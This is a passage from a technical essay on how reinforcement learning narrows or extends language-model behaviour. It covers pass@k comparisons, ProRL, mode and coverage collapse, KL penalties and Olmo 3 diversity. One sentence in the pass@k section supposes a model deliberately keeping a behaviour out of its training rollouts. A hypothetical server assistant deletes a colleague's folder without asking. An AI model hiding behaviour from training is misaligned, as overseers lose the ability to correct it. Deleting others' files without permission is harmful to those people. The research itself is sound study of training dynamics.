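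The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20.

The six algorithms raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems from 10.2 percent to between 23.8 and 28.1 percent. The untrained model solved 69.1 percent of the same problems at least once in 256 attempts, so many solutions that it could find by repeated sampling were still uncommon after training.

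### Counting the questions gained and lost

An average can hide changes in which questions a model solves. Wu and colleagues, who first published their study in July 2025 and later revised it, sort questions by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither produced at least one correct answer. They gave models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 on most others. In the revised version, the overall counts are:

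| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost by training | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

For every model, more questions were solved only by the base model than only by the trained model. Questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2 percent of its total. For ProRL-1.5B-v1, only 5 of these 36 questions were in mathematics. On AIME 2024, its base model solved 93.3 percent of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while the trained model solved 83.3 percent.

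Chance affects these counts, because a question with a rare correct answer can count as solved in one sample and unsolved in the next. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. The split of 36 to 163 is far too uneven for that, while the split of 16 to 23 for Phi4-Reason-Plus is compatible with no change.

The number of gains also depends on how many were possible. A question counts as gained only if the base model failed on every one of thousands of attempts and the trained model then succeeded. The base models had already solved most of the questions, and many of the 400 to 800 that neither model solved may be too hard for models of this size. The study is therefore better evidence that training rarely lets a model solve new questions on standard benchmarks than that it cannot do so on suitable tasks.

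### Longer training and ProRL

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in 2025 with ProRL, a method for running reinforcement learning much longer than usual. It uses GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team reported solutions that they could not reach by sampling the base model, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model did poorly.

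ProRL-1.5B is also the main model in *The Invisible Leash?*, and four researchers worked on both papers. Wu and colleagues tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, focusing on tasks that the ProRL team had described as hard for the base model.

| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Attempts in the larger test | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
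| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet planning | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

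The base model eventually caught up with ProRL on the first two tasks, stayed behind at the largest budget on the next three, and overtook it on the last two. The 20-vertex graph colouring task is the strongest evidence here that training can reach behaviour the base model rarely produces. On more than half of those questions, the base model found no valid colouring in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model answered 88 percent correctly on its first attempt.

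Part of the original gap came from formatting. The base model often gave a right answer in a form the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, while ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and generally used the expected form. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and widened the rules for extracting answers before comparing the models, so their figures differ from those in the ProRL paper. The gains in the table remain after that correction.

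If training takes a model from almost never solving a task to almost always solving it, the model's samples must have contained something to reinforce. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could already do the individual steps, such as colouring one vertex consistently with its neighbours, but seldom completed a whole solution without a mistake. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Combining steps the model already takes

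Suppose that fixing the fault on the full disk takes three steps, and the server assistant gets each step right one time in a hundred. The complete fix then has a probability of one in a million, so training would probably never sample it. But training would sample the individual steps. If training on other prompts rewards the steps separately and raises the probability of each to 50 percent, the complete fix has a probability of 12.5 percent, and a group of eight rollouts contains it about two times in three. The policy has then learned to produce a response that it would almost never have sampled at the start, even though the reward model scores that response the same way as before.

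Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when training on final answers alone can produce such combinations. In their model, a policy builds a solution by choosing one of a fixed set of skills at each step, and a verifier checks only the end result. For each skill and step they define the task-advantage ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill chosen at this step})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill not chosen at this step})}.$$

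If the ratio is above 1, the average update makes the skill more likely at that step, and if it is below 1, less likely. When every correct step has a clear advantage of this kind, training provably recovers the whole correct sequence, and the number of updates needed grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence.

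The ratio depends on the base model as well as on the problem. A policy can answer a yes-or-no question by guessing, which is right half the time, or by reasoning. If it makes so many mistakes that its reasoning leads to the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the ratio for reasoning is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and training pushes the policy towards guessing. If a better base model's reasoning is right 70 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.4, and the same training teaches it to reason.

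The proof counts updates, but not how many responses the training code must draw for each prompt before one passes the verifier. For the three-step repair, the first update would take about a million draws. The model also assumes that the skills already exist and that training changes only which ones the policy chooses. So the result shows when a policy can learn to combine abilities it already has, given enough successful samples, but not whether it can learn new ones.

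Experiments on combining skills mostly agree with this. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69.4 percent of the longer chains right, against 40.3 percent after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model got 78.4 percent, against 58.5 percent. The policies had not trained on chains of three, so the skill carried over. But the experiment did not include a base model given thousands of attempts, so it doesn't settle whether the base model could have found these solutions by sampling.

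Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of sub-calculations. After training, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and produced tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on deep trees that lean to the right.

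Reinforcement learning is more limited when the base model lacks the needed skill. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical generalization, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on polygon rotation problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13 percent. On problems that require a different strategy from the one practised, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In the matrix rank setting, the base model had done unusually well on these unfamiliar problems, and training lowered its accuracy.

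*Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly distinguishes having component skills from being able to combine them. It concludes that a model may still learn a task it has never fully completed. It also reports work by Qin and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out plans they already knew, and that weak planning limited the models on unfamiliar problems.

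For premise 2, this means that counting complete responses overstates how much behaviour the policy cannot learn. A policy can learn a combination it never sampled if it samples the parts often and the rewards favour them. The premise is stronger when some necessary part is almost absent from the rollouts.

### What counts as new behaviour

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model can in principle produce any response. The claim that reinforcement learning finds nothing new is trivially true if "new" means impossible for the base model. Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore call a question accessible only if the model solves it with more than some minimum probability. Under this definition, training can make a question accessible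 by raising the model's probability of solving it from negligible to noticeable.

Sampling settings make the test results harder to interpret, because they rule out some responses that the model could produce in training. Both teams tested models at a temperature of 0.6, which exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, and with a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95 percent. If a model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, the temperature setting shrinks the second to about 0.05 percent, and top-p then discards it. In training, Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

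A model that fails all $k$ attempts may still be able to succeed. At 95 percent confidence, its success rate could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, there is a 60 percent chance that it will fail all of 256 attempts. In the 20-vertex graph colouring task, the base model had solved 29 percent of the questions after 256 attempts, 41 percent after 1,024 and 90 percent after 4,096. Anyone who stopped testing at 256 or 1,024 attempts would have wrongly concluded that the model could not solve most of the questions. A model could also deliberately keep a behaviour out of its rollouts, in which case how often the behaviour occurred during training would be a poor guide to how often it would occur afterwards.

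Very large samples bring the opposite problem, because a model may hit the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so pure guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time, and almost certainly in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model whose wrong answers vary widely is more likely to get lucky than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. This could account for part of the base models' lead at large $k$. Yue and colleagues checked by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the GSM8K school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Base models also caught up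 on programming problems, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a program has to pass all its tests.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. This replaced only about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent on its own.

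So the untrained model could already write nearly all of a successful solution, and training mostly changed a few choices along the way. Those changes had large effects, making the answers almost twice as long. Simple sharpening, which samples the untrained model in a way that favours its own most probable responses, did not reproduce the gain and did no better overall than ordinary methods on the AIME problems. Training therefore did something other than exaggerate the base model's existing preferences. Whether this counts as a new ability or better use of an old one is partly a matter of definition, but it fits the idea that training reaches new results by changing steps that the policy samples.

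### Evidence from larger models

The published comparisons use fairly small models. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses for models of up to 14 billion, and the *Composition-RL* tests stopped at 30 billion. The token-replacement study is from October 2026 but used models of 3, 4 and 8 billion. None of these papers compares a large 2026 model with its own base model at thousands of attempts per question.

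Tu and colleagues compared two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the second of which DeepSeek produced from V3's base model with reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. On the questions that both models attempted, V3 was 27.5 percent accurate and R1 was 34.6 percent accurate. Behaviour therefore changed after reinforcement learning at scale, but the comparison doesn't measure how often V3 would have found the same answers with more attempts.

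Outside researchers can make the full comparison only if a developer releases the model from both before and after reinforcement learning, which companies seldom do for their most capable systems. The comparison also takes a lot of compute, with the mathematics questions in the ProRL comparison alone requiring about 12.7 million responses from each model. Thousands of attempts per task would take far more compute for an agent that spends hours on each episode.

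Yue and colleagues' own runs lasted a few hundred steps on 2,000 problems. Raising the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would eventually overtake it. ProRL's results on graph colouring suggest that longer training can do so on some tasks, particularly when the training data include problems of the same kind.

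## How training narrows what the policy samples

Premise 2 also covers behaviour that becomes rare during training. A response can be common when reinforcement learning starts and almost absent a few hundred steps later, and the reward model then has few chances to score it. This may have happened with the questions that Wu and colleagues counted as lost, which a base model answered and its trained version did not.

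In one form of this narrowing, called mode collapse, the policy concentrates on a few kinds of response although others are equally good, or nearly so. Suppose the server assistant starts out with four ways of freeing disk space: clearing temporary files, compressing old logs, moving archives to cheaper storage, and deleting a colleague's folder without asking. Mode collapse would mean that it always clears temporary files, although compressing logs and moving archives work just as well. Two other changes resemble mode collapse. Training can remove a bad response, such as deleting the folder, or it can make the wording less random, so that an assistant that used to report its work in a dozen phrasings now always uses one.

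For premise 2, losing phrasings of an action matters less than losing the action itself. A policy that samples ten phrasings of the same action learns about only one action, so losing nine of them has little effect. If the policy stops sampling the action, the reward model can no longer give feedback on it.

### Why probability gathers on one response

Expected reward is an average of scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so a policy maximizes expected reward by giving all its probability to the highest-scoring response. If one response scores 0.90 and another 0.89, expected reward is highest when the second has zero probability. If two responses tie for the highest score, every split of probability between them gives the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour keeping both.

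A KL penalty softens this, but it still magnifies small gaps in score. In the closed-form optimum from the first section, the odds between responses $a$ and $b$ are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

With a penalty weight of 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148.

| Gap in score | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.02 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 1 |
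|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 million | 20 | 1.3 |

In the first section's example, clearing temporary files scored 0.9, while listing the largest folders and asking which to remove scored 0.6. If the base model asks 30 percent of the time and clears files 20 percent of the time, then at β = 0.02 the optimal policy clears files about 2 million times as often as it asks. The policy would practically never ask, even though asking is a decent response and the reward model scored it correctly.

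At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, two responses with exactly the same score keep the relative odds they had under the base policy, but even a small difference in score can change those odds greatly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing expected reward leads to collapse even between equally good outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure toward collapse. The closed-form solution contradicts this for ties if training reaches the optimum.

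Training may also have a different optimum from the one intended. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied how training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens. Popular implementations of GRPO add an estimate directly to the training loss. Differentiating it does not give the gradient of the intended penalty, because the calculation leaves out how changing the weights alters which responses the policy samples. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the result is the gradient of the KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. That divergence mainly penalises the policy for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model.

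Shah and colleagues compared four ways of including the penalty while training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. Only one gave an unbiased gradient, which was to subtract from the score the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, and those runs were stable. Adding the log-ratio to the loss instead contributed a gradient that averaged zero, so it imposed no penalty, and some of those runs became unstable. The factor of 148 therefore applies to the objective that developers write down, but their code may optimize a somewhat different one.

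### How ties break

Chance can make a policy favour one of two equally good responses, because drawing a response can make it more likely to be drawn again. Suppose both score 1, each starts at 50 percent, and the training code doesn't subtract an average from the scores. With the table policy from earlier and a learning rate of 0.5, drawing one of them raises its probability to 62 percent, and drawing it again raises it to 71 percent. Drawing the rarer response changes the logits more, in the opposite direction, so the gap between the logits does not change on average. But the typical change shrinks as the split becomes more lopsided, so the policy spends most of its time at lopsided splits.

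Subtracting the average score stops this when every response scores the same, because every advantage is then zero. It doesn't stop a related drift when worse responses are also present. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$, Sinha and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the advantages. If the two outcomes are equally good, their advantages are equal, and they are positive as long as the policy still produces something worse. The more probable outcome then gets the larger push, and its lead grows.

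An example with three responses is enough to show the size of the effect. Two good responses score 1 and start with probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, and a poor one scores 0 and starts at 50 percent. Under exact gradient ascent without a KL penalty, the probabilities change as follows.

| Poor response | First good response | Second good response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |
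| 0.01% | 97.4% | 2.5% |

Sinha and colleagues describe this feedback as exponential growth that ends with all the probability on one outcome. In the three-response case, the odds between the two good responses keep widening, but ever more slowly, because their advantage shrinks as the poor response disappears. If the policy had no poor response at the start, the exact gradient would be zero and the split between the good responses would not change.

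In an experiment on a small grid, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained using GRPO with a bonus for randomness found both destinations early in training, but it ended up going to the first almost every time because it was more likely to reach that one at the start. In the same way, the server assistant might settle on clearing temporary files because there are many ways to do it, while moving archives takes one particular sequence of commands.

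### A confident policy barely moves

A policy that has concentrated on one choice is also hard to shift. RRV and colleagues calculate how much one update changes the probability of a sampled token, given a learning rate $\eta$ and an advantage $A$. If the model already gives the token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, the change is about $\eta A \epsilon^2$. If $N$ tokens share the probability equally, it is about $\eta A \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$.

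For a token with a 99 percent probability, $\epsilon^2$ is 0.0001. For one of two tokens with a 50 percent probability each, the corresponding factor is 0.25, so the same score changes the probability 2,500 times as much. The formula also holds for negative advantages. If the assistant gives the first token of a command a 99 percent probability and the reward model gives the result a low score, the penalty hardly lowers that token's probability.

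Rewarding the alternative does not solve the problem. If its probability is $\epsilon$, its average gain in probability is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, as it was for the rare good action in the two-action example.

The formula describes one token position under one update and leaves out the effects of shared weights. RRV and colleagues tested its practical implication by giving a model more variety before reinforcement learning. They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write up to 64 different correct solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics questions, then fine-tuned it on them and applied GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts was 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone. Models trained on more varied solutions also did better than one fine-tuned on its own correct solutions without deliberate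 variety, so the gain does not come only from extra fine-tuning.

### When the best response becomes rarer

The mechanisms described so far concentrate probability on good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient can also make the policy stop sampling the best response, even when the base model produces it often. They call this coverage collapse.

Their proof uses one prompt and a policy that is a table of logits. Let $\varepsilon$, which is at most 1/64, be the shortfall in expected reward that the developer is willing to accept. The best response scores 1 and has a base probability of one in six, so it takes 6 draws from the base model on average to produce it. The runner-up scores $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and has a base probability of one in three. Many responses that score 0 share the remaining half of the probability. Training uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling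 error, and the penalty for moving away from the base model can have any fixed strength, including zero.

Huang and colleagues prove that a policy can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, and stay there, only after passing through a point where the best response is exponentially rare. At that point, the average number of draws needed to see it lies between $\frac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. The average reward rises at every step on the way there.

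| Accepted shortfall ε | Average draws needed at the worst point | Minimum gradient steps to recover, at a learning rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | between 2 and 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | between 390 and 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | between 10 billion and 220 billion | 57 billion |

The first row is not worrying, because its range includes the 6 draws that the base model needed. The collapse becomes drastic only when the developer requires a very small shortfall. In the last row, the best response scores only 0.0003 higher than the runner-up, so a policy that settles on the runner-up loses almost no score. This would matter only if such a small difference in score reflected an important difference in behaviour.

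A less extreme example shows how the collapse starts. Huang and colleagues used 100 worthless responses, a best response that scores 1 and starts at probability 1/16, and a runner-up that scores 0.8 and starts at 1/3. The average score is initially 0.33. Multiplying each response's advantage by its probability gives a push of 0.042 on the best response's logit and 0.157 on the runner-up's. Under a softmax, a response's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average over all responses, which is 0.054 here. The best response therefore becomes less likely from the first step, although it has the highest advantage. The average reward still improves because the runner-up replaces worthless responses.

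Once the second-best response dominates, training stalls until the best response slowly recovers, as in the three-action problem described earlier. The simulated policy took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 under a penalty with a weight of about 0.042, the strongest that let it reach that reward with a small margin. DeepSeek's researchers used a similar weight of 0.04.

### Why a fixed penalty fails

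The KL penalty can prevent this by keeping the policy close to the base model, which often produces the best response, but only if the penalty is so strong that it also stops the policy from improving. In the proof, the base model is twice as likely to produce the runner-up as the best response. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the optimum has to multiply the odds in favour of the best response by at least 4. This means $e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$ must be at least 4, so the penalty weight $\beta$ can be at most about $2.2\,\varepsilon$, or about 0.0022 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

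A penalty that weak barely counteracts the collapse. If the best response has become 1,000 times rarer than in the base model, the penalty adds only $0.0022 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.015$ to its effective score, and the gradient multiplies that by the response's small probability. The pull back towards the base model becomes strong only after the response has nearly disappeared. With a weight of 1, the policy would stay close to the base model, but the optimum would raise the odds of the best response by only 0.3 percent.

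### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues show that a developer can use a strong penalty and still improve the policy by changing the reference model during training. The policy first trains under a strong penalty towards the base model, which allows only a small improvement. The developer then makes the improved policy the new reference and trains again, and so on. If each stage reached its optimum exactly, the policy after $t$ stages would be

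$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(t\, r(y)/\beta\big).$$

A single stage with a penalty weight of $\beta/t$ would have the same optimum, but the policy would take a different path to it. With resets, every stage raises the best response's odds against every worse response, so its probability never falls. Each stage is also small enough for gradient ascent to complete without the policy drifting far from its reference. In the simulation, resetting every 100 steps brought the policy to 0.99 in 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps did so in 520.

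Real training completes each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if every stage ends close enough to its optimum. In that case, the policy produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did, at every stage and for most prompts. The proof allows very little error. With a base model that needs 6 draws, a penalty weight of 1 and an accepted shortfall of 0.01, the formula gives 249 stages, each ending within a KL divergence of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ of its optimum. The guarantee then covers about 80 percent of prompts. The condition is sufficient, but training may well succeed when stages end much further from their optima, as it did in the simulation.

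The full guarantees, which also cover the number of samples and gradient steps, depend on further assumptions. The policy must be a softmax over fixed features, as if a developer adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained network, and the reward must be linear in the same features. The theory treats each response as a single unit and doesn't cover agents that act over many steps. Huang and colleagues expect the main idea to apply to richer models but do not prove it. Some developers already reset the reference, as in ProRL and the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2. Others take only one to four gradient steps between resets, keep the reference fixed or omit the penalty.

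Resets protect the best response but don't preserve variety. Over 249 stages with a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 0.1 in score multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response relative to the lower-scoring one by $e^{24.9}$, about 65 billion. The policy would still sample the top-scoring way of freeing disk space but lose every way that scores slightly lower. Resets also don't protect the best response if the base model almost never produces it.

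### Where the narrowing happened in Olmo 3

Language models usually go through other training before reinforcement learning, and these stages also narrow what the policy produces. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers also published the intermediate versions. All the versions they tested had 7 billion parameters and came from the same pretrained model.

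Two lineages, Think and Instruct, went through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate written examples. Direct preference optimization then trained it on pairs of existing responses to favour the preferred one. Finally, the model went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. In a third lineage, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

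Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions on contested values. They measured diversity mainly by converting each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distance between pairs. The table gives the changes as percentages of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

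| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all the loss of variety happened before reinforcement learning. In Think, imitating two teachers removed most of the variety, and reinforcement learning slightly increased what was left. The fine-tuned Think model had lost 62 percent of the pretrained model's variety. Instruct's first stage, fine-tuning on broader data, restored some of it, reducing the loss to 38 percent.

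The responses became less varied in meaning, but their wording showed little sign of narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues calculated an effective number of distinct responses among the 16, which is 1 if all have the same meaning and 16 if they have nothing in common. It fell from about 3.4 in the pretrained model to about 1.8 at the end of the Think and Instruct lineages. Over the same stages, the variety of words and phrases stayed the same or rose. On story prompts in Think, a measure of this variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

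To separate mode collapse from the removal of errors, one study compared the loss of diversity among all responses with the loss among correct responses only, on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the loss that remained among correct responses was 83 percent on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on one programming benchmark and under 10 percent on another. So the trained models lost diversity on the last benchmark mostly because they gave fewer wrong answers, while on the instruction-following test their correct answers had become less varied.

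RL-Zero may have kept 93 percent of the pretrained model's diversity partly because reinforcement learning changed little on tasks such as the GSM8K school problems. The RL-Zero models answered between 50 and 61 percent of those problems correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. The type of reward also mattered. A model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99 percent of its diversity on average, and models rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. Reinforcement learning caused a large loss in Instruct, where it removed 37 percent of the pretrained model's diversity on GSM8K, the biggest loss at any stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

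The argument about reward models needs a correction, because reinforcement learning is often not the stage that narrows the policy most. A developer who wants varied rollouts may have to change the earlier stages. But reinforcement learning is still affected, because its rollouts come from the policy those stages produced. If supervised fine-tuning has taught the server assistant one way of freeing disk space, the reward model mostly scores that way from the first step. For Think and Instruct, reinforcement learning therefore starts from an already narrowed model.

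The study measured narrowing in common behaviour. It drew sixteen responses per prompt, with settings that favour likely tokens, so it cannot show what happened to a response with a probability of one in ten thousand. The loss of variety among frequent responses makes a similar loss among rare ones plausible, but the study did not measure it. The study also covered only one family of fairly small models and compared their final answers, not the reasoning behind them.

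### When narrowing is desirable

Much of this narrowing is intended. A company wants the server assistant to stop deleting colleagues' folders, for example. In the Olmo 3 tests, judges preferred the narrowed models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time. Narrowing can also help with safety, because testers who sample a thousand rollouts from a less varied policy see a larger share of what it will do in the situations they test. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that preserving diversity can also preserve undesirable responses if the reward doesn't penalize them enough.

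This reply works well for behaviour that became rare because the policy tried it and received low scores. It is weaker for behaviour that disappeared through competition, early chance in sampling or a narrow set of examples, because the reward model's judgment had little to do with those losses. If the server assistant stops asking before it removes anything because clearing temporary files scored slightly higher, it becomes more predictable on ordinary days. But when there are no temporary files left to clear, it will need a response that the reward model seldom scored during training.

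Narrowing is also harmful when the surviving response is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions. For every model, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than a single attempt, because the models had converged on the misconception.

### Changing what the policy maximizes

Developers who do want several good responses usually add a penalty or bonus that works against the concentration. Sinha and colleagues propose changing the objective itself, by dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. They call this inverse probability scaling. The division cancels the factor of probability in the policy gradient:

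$$\sum_o p(o)\, \frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\, \nabla \log p(o) = \sum_o r(o)\, \nabla \log p(o).$$

The training code treats the $p(o)$ in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, the objective would reduce to the sum of all the rewards, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient would be zero. The right-hand side is also the gradient for imitating a set of examples in which each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. When no reward is negative, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely.

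The method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of a GRPO group and sets a minimum for that estimate to prevent extreme weights. Sinha and colleagues tested it on problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions, and measured the proportion of those solutions that the trained models produced when sampled repeatedly.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
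| Causal graphs that fit a set of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

A separate test on designing molecules compared the method with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this. With 10,000 scorings, the new method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, while REINVENT found 418.

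These tasks suit the method because a program can tell whether two outcomes are the same. Free text has no such test, and if every response in a group counts as a different outcome, they all get the same weight and the scaling changes nothing. Sinha and colleagues note that the estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the method does not directly apply to algorithms such as PPO that train a value model.

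Making probability proportional to reward is also a poor target for a safety-relevant task. If the server assistant had only its four original responses, scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, it would end up choosing the lowest-scoring one, deleting the colleague's folder, 8 percent of the time. Ordinary training would push that probability towards zero. A developer could avoid this by scoring the deletion at 0, but would have to do the same for every response the policy should never give.

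Inverse probability scaling removes only one of the two limits in the policy gradient. With exact gradients, it would reinforce the one-in-a-million response that fixes the underlying fault at least as strongly as a common response with the same score. But the training code can scale only the rewards of responses that appear in the group, because other responses get no score. In a group of 16, a response that appears once has an estimated probability of 1/16, so the method multiplies its reward by at most 16.

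## How training on sampled behaviour changes unsampled behaviour

Premise 3 is that what the policy learns on sampled behaviour does not reliably determine how it behaves elsewhere. Language models clearly do generalize, so whether the premise is true depends on how often training on sampled behaviour changes unsampled behaviour, and in which direction.

### A formula for the side effects of an update

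Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive a formula for how one update affects a response that the policy did not sample. Suppose the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A(x,y)$. The training code then moves the weights by $\eta\, A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is small, the log-probability of any other response $y'$ to any prompt $x'$ changes by

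$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\, K, \qquad K = \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

Each of the two gradients is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely. Their dot product $K$ measures how similar the two directions are. It is positive if a small step along one gradient makes both responses more likely, negative if the step makes the other response less likely, and zero if the step has no first-order effect on the other response.

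The formula doesn't include the reward model's score for $y'$. The advantage is that of the sampled response, and the similarity depends only on the policy. The probability of $y'$ can therefore rise or fall, whatever its score would have been. When the policy does sample $y'$, the similarity is that of $y'$ with itself, which is the squared length of its gradient and cannot be negative. To first order, then, a penalty for a response lowers that response's own probability, while a penalty for a different response may lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged.

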